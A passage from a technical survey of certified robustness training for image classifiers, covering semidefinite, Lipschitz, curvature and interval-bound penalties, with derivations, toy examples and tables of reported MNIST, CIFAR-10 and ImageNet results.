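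Along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the margin changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient. This gradient is $W^\top \text{diag}(v)\, s$, where $s$ lists the slopes of the activations. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, depending on the input. The derivation allows every slope to take any value from 0 to 1 in any combination, and at this point the input drops out of the bound. The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is its largest product with a vector $u$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and 1, so

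$$m(x + \delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \epsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^h,\; u \in [-1,1]^d} u^\top W^\top \text{diag}(v)\, s,$$

with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units.

This maximum is still hard to compute, for much the same reason as Max-Cut. The relaxation first rescales $s$ to run from $-1$ to 1 and stacks 1, $u$ and $s$ into one vector $q$ with $D = d + h + 1$ entries. The expression becomes $\tfrac14 q^\top M q$ for a symmetric matrix $M$ built from the weights, and it depends on $q$ only through the products $q_i q_j$. The relaxation then replaces the matrix of these products with any positive semidefinite matrix $P$ whose diagonal entries are at most 1. In effect, each number $q_i$ becomes a vector of length at most 1, and each product becomes a dot product. The allowed matrices form a convex set, so a solver can find the new maximum, which is never below the original.

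Solving such a program at every training step would be too slow. Duality turns the maximum over $P$ into a minimum over a new vector $c$:

$$\max_P \langle M, P \rangle = \min_c \Big[ D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \text{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) \Big].$$

Here $\langle M, P\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products of $M$ and $P$, and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Every choice of $c$ gives a valid upper limit, so gradient descent can adjust $c$ together with the weights without solving the program. The training objective is the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the bracket for each pair of classes. Unlike the penalty in an upper-bound loss, this term is added outside the loss, as weight decay is, and does not shrink as the margins grow.

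The networks from the previous section, which all compute $2x_1$ but have a second column of $(t, -t)$ in $W_1$, are a useful test. Their semidefinite limit is $\epsilon(1 + \sqrt{1 + t^2})$. The table gives lower limits on the margin at $(0.5, 0)$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| $t$ | True worst margin | Semidefinite | Product of spectral norms | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.717 | 0.8 |
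| 1 | 0.8 | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.488 | −0.131 | 0 |

The semidefinite bound also penalises needless cancellation, but less severely than IBP. The spectral column includes a factor of $\sqrt d$, because a corner of the max-norm ball is $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$ from the centre in Euclidean distance. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that factor is 28.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained five MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared weights), one with a penalty on the spectral norm, one with adversarial training and one with the semidefinite penalty. The network with the semidefinite penalty had a clean test error of 4.2%. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, PGD raised its error to about 15%, well below the certified upper bound of 35%. PGD raised the error of both norm-penalised networks above 35%. The adversarially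 trained network had an error of only 11% under PGD, but its semidefinite bound was far higher.

They also exchanged networks with Kolter and Wong, who had trained the same architecture on a bound from linear programming.

| Bound used in training | Error under PGD | Semidefinite limit on error | Linear-programming limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programming | 22% | 93% | 26% |

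Each bound is informative on the network trained with it and nearly useless on the other, although both networks resist PGD fairly well. As with IBP, training on a bound tightens that particular bound.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang later explained the mismatch in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The linear-programming bound is tight when few ReLUs can switch between on and off within the ball. On a typical input, 20% of the hidden units switched in the network trained with that bound, compared with 75% in the network trained with the older semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound limits the gradient over the whole input space, so it is loose on a network that is flat near the data and steep elsewhere.

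Their new relaxation considers each input separately and handles several layers. On a sample of 1000 test images, it lowered the limit for the semidefinite network from 35% to 20%, so slack accounted for about 15 points of the original limit. It also gave a limit of 18% for a four-layer adversarially trained network, whose error under PGD was 9%. However, it takes around 25 minutes per image, which is far too slow for use in training.

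### Putting the Lipschitz bound inside the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues train deep networks on the product of layer norms. Before computing the cross-entropy, they add $\sqrt2\, c L_F$ to every logit except the correct one, where $c$ is the radius they want to certify. With two classes the loss becomes

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m + \sqrt2\, c L_F}\big).$$

If $L_F$ is a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, this is an upper-bound loss for $\ell_2$ perturbations of size $c$, and its penalty fades at large margins, as in the linear case. If $c$ is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the network computes a constant function.

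These methods estimate each layer's norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough. The estimates approach the norm from below, so the final certificate needs an extra allowance for error.

On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope the researchers could find. Lipschitz-margin training reduced this ratio to 1.42. Both ratios may overstate how loose the bound is, since the search may have missed steeper slopes. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network needed a median perturbation of only 0.97, so Lipschitz-margin training certified predictions for half of the test images at a radius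 where the attack changed most of the ordinary network's predictions.

They also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and compared their method with other penalties. The table gives accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack.

| Training | Clean | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval network | 98.30% | 17.92% | 0.94% |
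| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.27% | 20.35% | 1.39% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

Parseval networks and spectral-norm penalties also aim for a small Lipschitz constant, but in these experiments they did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because these methods do not enlarge the margins, and because batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, cancels their effect on the weights. The certificates were still small, with a median certified radius of about 0.029. A modified network trained with $c = 0.1$ raised this to over 0.08, but its accuracy dropped to 86%.

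### Curvature penalties

A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the margin could fall at the steepest possible rate from the first step. If the slope at the input is gentler and cannot change quickly, the margin falls more slowly. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) builds a certificate on this idea. It requires a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, because a ReLU's slope jumps.

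Let $K$ be an upper limit on how strongly the margin curves in any direction. To find the nearest point $x$ to an input $x_0$ at which the margin is zero, they minimise

$$\tfrac12 \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + \eta\, m(x)$$

for a multiplier $\eta$. The first term curves upwards at a rate of 1 in every direction, so the sum is convex as long as $|\eta| \le 1/K$, and an optimiser can find its minimum. The best $\eta$ gives a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary. If the minimum happens to lie on the boundary, the certificate is exact.

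The limit $K$ depends only on the weights, and training minimises the loss plus $\gamma K$. The reported results are for MNIST networks with sigmoid activations and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

| Layers | Clean, $\gamma = 0$ | Certified, $\gamma = 0$ | Clean, $\gamma = 0.01$ | Certified, $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.37% | 54.17% | 98.08% | 83.53% |
| 3 | 98.37% | 0.00% | 97.71% | 88.33% |
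| 4 | 98.39% | 0.00% | 97.41% | 89.61% |

The formula for $K$ in deeper networks contains products of layer norms, so the certificate is useless beyond two layers unless the network is trained with the penalty. Adding the penalty makes the certificate informative and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Certified accuracy still falls with depth at larger radii. When Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial training at a radius of 1.58, it fell from 69.79% with two layers to 53.19% with four.

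Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the optimisation with a formula. If the gradient at the input has norm $g$, the margin is at least $m - g\epsilon - \tfrac12 K \epsilon^2$, which stays positive up to

$$\epsilon = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K}.$$

The curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius $m/L$ when $K \le 2L(L - g)/m$. For example, if $m = 1$, $L = 2$ and $g = 1$, the Lipschitz radius is 0.5, while the curvature radius is 0.62 at $K = 2$ and 0.5 at $K = 4$. So second-order information helps most at inputs where the slope is well below its global maximum.

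### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A designer can fix the Lipschitz constant instead of penalising it. If no layer can increase distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which certifies any $\ell_2$ radius below $m/\sqrt2$, where $m$ is the smallest margin. The certificate requires no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

It is difficult to keep layers from shrinking distances too much, which would also shrink the margins and the gradients during training. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, but a ReLU doesn't, because it sets negative values to zero. These networks therefore often use MaxMin, which only reorders values, putting the larger of each pair first. With MaxMin, a network can compute the absolute value with a tight Lipschitz bound. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin sorts the pair into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$,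 and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product of their norms is also 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of the absolute value.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Anil and colleagues that, in general, the product bound equals the network's Lipschitz constant when orthogonal layers are combined with MaxMin activations. The certified radius for an individual input may still be smaller than its distance to the decision boundary.

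Much of the work since then has aimed to make orthogonal convolutions computationally efficient and trainable. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) proposes one such layer, and *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of them in a software library. Semidefinite programs can bound the Lipschitz constant of a general network more accurately than a product of norms, but they scale poorly. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits the single large constraint into small random projections for each layer, which made it possible to train on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz-based certification to a billion parameters and improved on earlier ImageNet results.

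### When a penalty and a constraint are equivalent

Penalising the Lipschitz constant and bounding it by design are both still in use. According to *LipNeXt*, LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant and penalises their product, while BRONet builds 1-Lipschitz convolutions. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) covers the two approaches under separate headings, "Lipschitz through regularization" and "Lipschitz by design".

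The equivalence always holds in one direction. If certain weights minimise $L + \lambda R$ for a positive $\lambda$, they also minimise $L$ under the constraint that $R$ does not exceed its value at those weights. Otherwise, some other weights would have a lower loss and an equal or smaller penalty, and therefore a lower total.

The reverse holds, apart from degenerate cases, when $L$ and $R$ are convex functions of the weights, as in ridge regression. For neural networks it can fail. Suppose that only three settings of the weights are possible, with these values:

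| Setting | Loss $L$ | Penalty $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The constraint $R \le 2$ selects B, but no value of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ does, because B beats C only if $\lambda < 0.5$ and beats A only if $\lambda > 1.5$.

Dividing all the logits of a network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz but changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii, because $m$ and $L$ are divided by the same number. Constraining the true Lipschitz constant of the whole network therefore rules out no classifier and only stops training from lowering the loss by inflating the logits. The balance between accuracy and robustness then depends on the loss, for example on a fixed factor that multiplies the logits before the cross-entropy. With a large factor, small positive margins are enough for a low loss, whereas a small factor requires larger ones.

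A constraint on each layer is stricter. If both layers of the ReLU network for $|x|$ must have norm 1, the network computes $|x|/2$. The certificate still uses a slope bound of 1, so the certified radius is half what it could be.

### Why piecewise-linear networks need extra capacity

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) analyses a geometric problem that remains even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. A Lipschitz certificate at radius $\epsilon$ succeeds where the margin exceeds a fixed threshold. In a piecewise-linear network, such as one with ReLU or MaxMin activations, the edge of this region consists of flat pieces. These cannot exactly match the points at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ from a decision boundary with a corner, which form a rounded curve.

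Take two inputs and a margin of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is 1-Lipschitz. The decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The certificate covers points where $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds $\epsilon$, so the point $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ lies on its edge, although its distance from the boundary is $1.41\epsilon$. Adding a third linear piece gives the margin

$$\max\big(x_1,\; x_2,\; (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2\big),$$

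which has the same decision boundary and is still 1-Lipschitz. The farthest uncertified points are now only $1.08\epsilon$ away. The extra piece changes no prediction, and its only use is to make more of them provable. With more inputs the rounded part becomes a piece of a sphere, and the number of flat pieces needed to approximate it to a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the dimension.

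## Penalties computed by propagating bounds through the network

A bound computed from the weights alone has to hold for every possible input. Most certified training for max-norm perturbations instead computes a bound for each training input, which only has to hold in the ball around that input. It does this by propagating the whole ball through the network layer by layer, so the resulting penalty depends on the input as well as the weights.

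### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that the number $s$ entering a ReLU stays between $\ell$ and $u$ across the ball. If both limits are positive, the ReLU passes $s$ through, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Either way the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function. If $\ell < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable and needs an approximation. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, let its output $h$ take any value that satisfies

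$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge s, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(s - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

On a graph of $h$ against $s$, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at $(\ell, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the neuron never produces the other points in the triangle. The area is $u|\ell|/2$, so the relaxation is loosest for neurons whose $s$ can be either far below or far above zero.

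With every unstable ReLU relaxed in this way, finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program. Solving one for each training image and each rival class would take too long. Wong and Kolter use the dual program, in which any feasible choice of the variables gives a valid lower limit on the margin. They set these variables with a fixed formula instead of optimising them, so one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives the limit.

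### The dual bound

Their formula amounts to enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope $k = u/(u - \ell)$:

$$k s \;\le\; \max(0, s) \;\le\; k s + k|\ell|.$$

The backward pass starts from the margin and replaces each ReLU with a multiplication: by 1 if the neuron is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by $k$ if it is unstable. At the input it arrives at a vector of effective weights $\hat w$, and the limit is

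$$m(x + \delta) \;\ge\; \hat w \cdot x + \hat b - \epsilon \|\hat w\|_1 - D, \qquad D = \sum_{j:\, c_j < 0} |c_j|\, k_j |\ell_j|.$$

Here $\hat b$ collects the biases, the sum runs over unstable neurons, and $c_j$ is the coefficient of neuron $j$'s output in the margin once the later layers are linear. The pass must use the upper line wherever $c_j$ is negative, and $D$ is the amount by which this lowers the bound on the margin.

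The term $\epsilon\|\hat w\|_1$ is the deduction for a linear classifier, with $\hat w$ in place of $w$. For other balls it becomes $\epsilon$ times the dual norm. If no neuron is unstable, $D$ is zero, $\hat w$ is the gradient of the margin, and the limit is exact. For two classes the penalty is

$$R = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat w \cdot x + \hat b) + \epsilon\|\hat w\|_1 + D}\big) - L.$$

So each input has its own linear model, with its own norm penalty inside the loss and an extra charge for unstable neurons.

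For example, in the network $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ at the input $(0, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $k = \tfrac12$ and $\hat w = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The norm term and $D$ each subtract 0.5 from the clean margin of 2. The resulting lower bound is 1, which equals the true minimum.

In both networks that compute $2x_1$, every hidden neuron is always on. The backward pass multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so it gives $\hat w = (2, 0)$ and the exact limit of 0.8 for both. Unlike the IBP penalty, this penalty does not push training to remove the unnecessary cancellation.

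The formula requires $\ell$ and $u$, which Wong and Kolter compute from the first layer onwards by applying the same bound to each hidden neuron as if it were an output. This takes a pass for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron. Their MNIST network took about five hours to train for 100 epochs and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

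The results were strong for their time. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, certified accuracy was 94.18%, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.93% to 98.20%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, clean accuracy fell further, from 90.64% to 78.27%, and certified accuracy was 65.47%.

### IBP training

IBP training puts interval bounds into the loss instead, which makes each step much faster. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses random projections to save time, still took two minutes.

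Because these bounds take little computation, the method could be applied to larger networks. Gowal and colleagues obtained the first non-trivial guarantee on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and $\epsilon = 1/255$. Certified accuracy was 6.13% over 1,000 classes, where a constant guess would score 0.1%. Clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

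One of the IBP researchers' best-known results, a guaranteed error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, needs a correction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked them about it and report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that the run also included an adversarial-training loss. IBP training alone gave 73.52%.

### Why ε and λ start small

At the start of training, IBP limits on a network of ordinary size are extremely wide, because interval widths never cancel as they pass through the random weights. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated that a layer with $n$ inputs multiplies the average width by

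$$\frac{n}{2}\, \mathbb{E}|W|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose the starting weights, this factor is $\sqrt n/4$. For a layer with 32,768 inputs it is about 45, and two such layers would widen the intervals about 2,000 times.

Suppose the lower limits on all the margins of a ten-class network are $-1000$. The upper-bound loss is then about 1,000. A network that gives every class the same score on every input has a loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and no penalty. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss quickly by shrinking weights and switching neurons off, and training may never recover. Shi and colleagues report that IBP training without a long warm-up can diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution.

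At $\epsilon = 0$ the penalty is zero. Raising $\epsilon$ slowly lets the weights adapt while the bounds are still close to the clean margins. Using a small $\lambda$ helps less, because even $\lambda = 0.01$ leaves a penalty of about 10 in this example. This is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' finding that gradually increasing $\epsilon$ was necessary, whereas gradually increasing $\lambda$ mainly helped clean accuracy.

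The warm-up can take up much of the training. In their CIFAR-10 runs, Boopathy and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps at $\epsilon = 0$ and then raised $\epsilon$ to 8/255 over another 50,000. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier recipe with 900 warm-up epochs out of 2,000.

The penalty's final radius can also be chosen. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a radius larger than the test radius helps the guarantees carry over to new images. For MNIST tests at $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, they trained at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

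### CROWN-IBP

CROWN is a linear bound like Wong and Kolter's, but it chooses the lower line for each unstable ReLU separately, with slope 1 if $u > |\ell|$ and 0 otherwise. Applying CROWN to every hidden neuron is as slow as Wong and Kolter's method and takes about as much computation as one forward pass per neuron in the network. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP takes the hidden limits $\ell$ and $u$ from IBP and runs the linear backward pass only once, from the output. With $C$ classes, this pass takes about as much computation as $C$ forward passes.

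For the network that computes $2x_1$ with cancellation, CROWN-IBP gives the exact margin of 0.8, while IBP gives 0.6. But linear bounds are not always tighter than IBP. Changing the sign in the toy network gives $y = 2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, whose true minimum at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is 2, which IBP gives exactly. Wong and Kolter's lower line is negative when $s$ is negative, so their lower bound on $y$ is only 1.5. CROWN uses slope 0 here and also gives 2, but for a neuron whose input is bounded between $-1$ and 2, it would use slope 1 and allow an output of $-1$.

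This weakness may help explain why a network trained with one bound can have much lower certified accuracy under another. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and certified it with three bounds. Certified accuracy was 89.32% with IBP, 34.74% with CROWN and 2.23% with Wong and Kolter's bound.

During training, CROWN-IBP combines the two limits on each margin:

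$$\underline m = (1 - \beta)\, \underline m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, \underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

A weighted average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the loss remains an upper bound. In most runs $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 as $\epsilon$ rises, so training begins with the linear bound, when IBP is loosest, and ends with pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues remove the linear bound because they suspect it over-regularises at large radii. In one small network trained with a version of Wong and Kolter's method, the weights of a convolutional layer began to shrink at around $\epsilon = 0.2$, but they kept growing under CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta = 1$ throughout and reached a best certified accuracy of 53.97%, against 44.81% for their best IBP run.

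They also compared final values of $\lambda$, always starting from 0. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Final λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ½ | 50.99% | 27.32% |
| IBP | 1 | 41.57% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | ½ | 54.53% | 30.45% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 | 44.73% | 32.24% |

Doubling the coefficient lowers clean accuracy by between nine and ten points and raises certified accuracy by about two points, as expected of a regulariser that is already strong. Changing the bound used during warm-up improves both accuracies.

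### SingleProp

IBP carries two numbers per neuron through the network, in addition to the ordinary activation. SingleProp, the method of Boopathy and colleagues, carries only one. This is the half-gap $v$, half the distance between a neuron's upper and lower limits. SingleProp assumes that the ordinary activation $z$ lies at the centre of the limits, so that the neuron's range is $[z - v, z + v]$. The penalty has the same form as IBP's, with these limits in place of the interval limits:

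$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L\big((z - v) \circ y + (z + v) \circ (1 - y),\; y\big) - L(z, y)\,\big].$$

At the input, every $v$ equals $\epsilon$. Each layer then computes

$$v_{\text{next}} = |W|\, g(z, v),$$

where $g$ is the half-gap after the ReLU. To derive $g$, Boopathy and colleagues start from a linear bound with upper line $\alpha_U s + \beta_U$ and lower line $\alpha_L s + \beta_L$. Half the difference between the upper and lower limits, with $z$ substituted for their average, is

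$$g = \frac{\alpha_U + \alpha_L}{2}\, v + \frac{\beta_U - \beta_L}{2} + \frac{\alpha_U - \alpha_L}{2}\, z.$$

The lines depend on the neuron's state, which SingleProp determines from the signs of $z - v$ and $z + v$. One version, SingleProp-FastLin, uses the parallel lines of Wong and Kolter's bound, which other researchers call Fast-Lin. The other, SingleProp-Zero, uses a flat lower line at zero.

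| State of the neuron | SingleProp-Zero | SingleProp-FastLin |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | $v$ | $v$ |
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | $\tfrac12(z + v)$ | $\tfrac34 v + \tfrac12 z - \dfrac{z^2}{4v}$ |

For an unstable neuron with limits $z - v$ and $z + v$, IBP would give the range $[0, z + v]$ after the ReLU. Half its width is $\tfrac12(z + v)$, the same as in SingleProp-Zero. However, IBP moves the centre up to $\tfrac12(z + v)$, while SingleProp leaves it at the ordinary activation, $\max(0, z)$.

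As a result, the range can miss values that the neuron really takes. In $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the hidden neuron has $z = 0$ and $v = 1$. Its true outputs run from 0 to 1, but SingleProp-Zero gives a half-gap of ½ around 0, which is the range $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$. With $y$ as the margin of a two-class classifier, the penalties are:

| Bound | Lower limit on the margin | Penalty |
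|---|---|---|
| IBP (exact here) | 1 | 0.186 |
| SingleProp-FastLin | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| SingleProp-Zero | 1.5 | 0.074 |

Both versions of SingleProp underestimate the true rise in loss, so $L + R$ is not an upper bound. If all the neurons are stable, the centre does not shift, and SingleProp gives the same value as IBP. It gives 0.6 for the network that computes $2x_1$ with cancellation, so it still penalises the cancellation.

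Boopathy and colleagues checked the centring assumption on trained MNIST networks. The distances between $z$ and the centre of the linear limits summed to less than $10^{-6}$, or 0.018 when they divided each distance by the width of its interval. Together, these sums imply that the off-centre intervals were only about 0.00005 wide on average, far narrower than one would expect at $\epsilon = 0.3$, so the check may not be very informative about the radius used in training.

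SingleProp needs one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass per training step, while IBP needs two extra forward passes. Training with SingleProp was 1.54 to 2.24 times faster than with IBP. The table gives the results at the training radius, with IBP as the verifier for both methods. The MNIST networks use SingleProp-Zero, and the CIFAR-10 networks use SingleProp-FastLin.

| Network and radius | IBP clean | IBP certified | SingleProp clean | SingleProp certified |
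|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST, 0.3 | 96.21% | 84.82% | 94.71% | 82.93% |
| Medium MNIST, 0.3 | 97.17% | 88.63% | 97.45% | 86.05% |
| Small CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.46% | 25.99% | 37.79% | 24.51% |
| Large CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.80% | 25.68% | 44.36% | 21.94% |

The gap on the small MNIST network is wider over five runs, with certified accuracy averaging 84.00% for IBP and 80.65% for SingleProp, whose results also varied more. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 350 epochs, compared with 3,200 in the work of Gowal and colleagues, so neither column shows the best the method could reach.

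These networks can be certified even though their training loss gave no guarantee. Unlike adversarial training, SingleProp penalises the widths of the intervals, so training narrows them. In the regularisation view, a penalty therefore has to push the weights towards networks that the verifier can handle, but it does not have to be a valid bound. A valid bound may still help somewhat, since SingleProp-Zero differs from IBP mainly in where it centres the intervals, and its certified accuracy was a few points lower.

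The approximation used in training also affects how much accuracy each verifier can certify. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, an IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 34% with IBP but only 14% with Fast-Lin. A network trained with SingleProp-FastLin reached 30% with IBP and 29% with Fast-Lin.

### Penalising the size of the boxes

If training works by narrowing the intervals, a penalty can also target their widths directly. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, add the squared widths of all the boxes to the usual IBP mixture:

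$$\kappa L + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{IBP}} + \sum_{k} \|u_k - \ell_k\|_2^2,$$

where $\ell_k$ and $u_k$ contain the limits at layer $k$. Their motivation is the wrapping effect. If a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. A second such rotation doubles the original length, although the true set has not grown.

When the network computes $2x_1$ with cancellation, the bounds have width 0.4 at each hidden neuron and 0.8 at the output, so the added term is 0.96. Without cancellation, the term is 0.24. Because the term is outside the cross-entropy, it does not shrink when predictions are confident, and in this it is like weight decay.

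The extra term mainly made training more stable. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ two and a half times faster than usual on MNIST, ordinary IBP training failed to converge, but training with the extra term succeeded. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ordinary IBP training certified nothing for over 100 epochs, while training with the extra term made steady progress. They also found that hidden boxes shrink by themselves whenever IBP training succeeds.

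Their final results at 8/255 need more caution. They reported certified accuracies of 36% to 40% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues presented two years later as an improvement on earlier work. One of the IBP runs in their comparison also failed, with a certified accuracy of zero.

### Penalising unstable ReLUs

An exact verifier may have to consider two cases for every unstable ReLU. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, reduce the number of such neurons by adding to the loss, for each ReLU,

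$$-\tanh(1 + u\ell).$$

The product $u\ell$ is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, and its absolute value is then twice the area of the relaxation triangle, so the penalty also makes linear relaxations tighter. Its gradient is weak for neurons that are far from stable, because tanh flattens out there.

Xiao and colleagues compute $\ell$ and $u$ with interval arithmetic, but combine the term with adversarial training, so the total is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates come from an exact verifier with a limit of 120 seconds per image. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, a strong version of the penalty left only 16% as many unstable ReLUs and made verification 65 times faster, for one point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the effects were larger:

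| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the stability term | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| With the stability term | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

The penalty made the network less accurate and less resistant to attack, but nearly tripled the share of predictions that the verifier could prove robust. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to faster verification.

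Ordinary penalties on the weights can also help an exact verifier. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the verifier proved robustness on 19% of a sample of 100 images, given an hour per image. After $\ell_1$ regularisation and the removal of very small weights, it proved robustness on 89.13% of the full test set within two minutes per image, and clean accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points.

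### Warm-up terms

Shi and colleagues use penalties only while $\epsilon$ is rising. They choose starting weights that keep the width of the bounds the same, on average, from one layer to the next. They also add batch normalisation after every layer, because otherwise training could reduce the widths simply by making all the activations small.

With $\Delta_i$ for the average interval width at layer $i$ and $\Delta_0$ for the width at the input, their tightness term is

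$$\frac{1}{\tau M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{ReLU}\!\left(\tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of hidden layers and $\tau$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With $\tau = \tfrac12$, a layer adds nothing until its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input.

Another term is meant to discourage dead neurons. A neuron that is always off has an interval of zero width after its ReLU, so IBP training tends to switch neurons off, which reduces the network's capacity. The term compares how much the always-on and always-off neurons contribute to the mean and variance of their layer and penalises a large imbalance.

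The coefficient of these two terms falls to zero as $\epsilon$ reaches its target, whereas the coefficient of the IBP penalty usually rises. After the warm-up, the loss is the pure IBP loss. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs and five runs per setting:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no batch normalisation | 42.92% | 30.57% |
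| IBP, full batch normalisation | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Also with the new starting weights | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Also with both warm-up terms | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The warm-up terms raised both clean and certified accuracy, although they were absent from the final loss. The result therefore depends on the path the weights take during training as well as on the final loss. This limits what the formula $L + \lambda R$ can explain about lost accuracy.

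### Comparison of the penalties

For the last three rows, the table gives the added term in place of $R$.

| Method | Form of $R$ or added term | Extra cost per step | True bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Loss at the dual limits, minus $L$ | A pass per input dimension and per unstable neuron | Yes |
| IBP | Loss at the interval limits, minus $L$ | Two forward passes | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | Loss at a mixture of interval and linear limits, minus $L$ | IBP plus about $C$ forward passes while $\beta > 0$ | Yes |
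| SingleProp | Loss at the limits $z \pm v$, minus $L$ | One forward pass | No |
| Box size | Sum of squared interval widths | Little beyond IBP | No, but added to the IBP loss |
| ReLU stability | $-\tanh(1 + u\ell)$ for each ReLU | Interval limits, on top of the attack | No |
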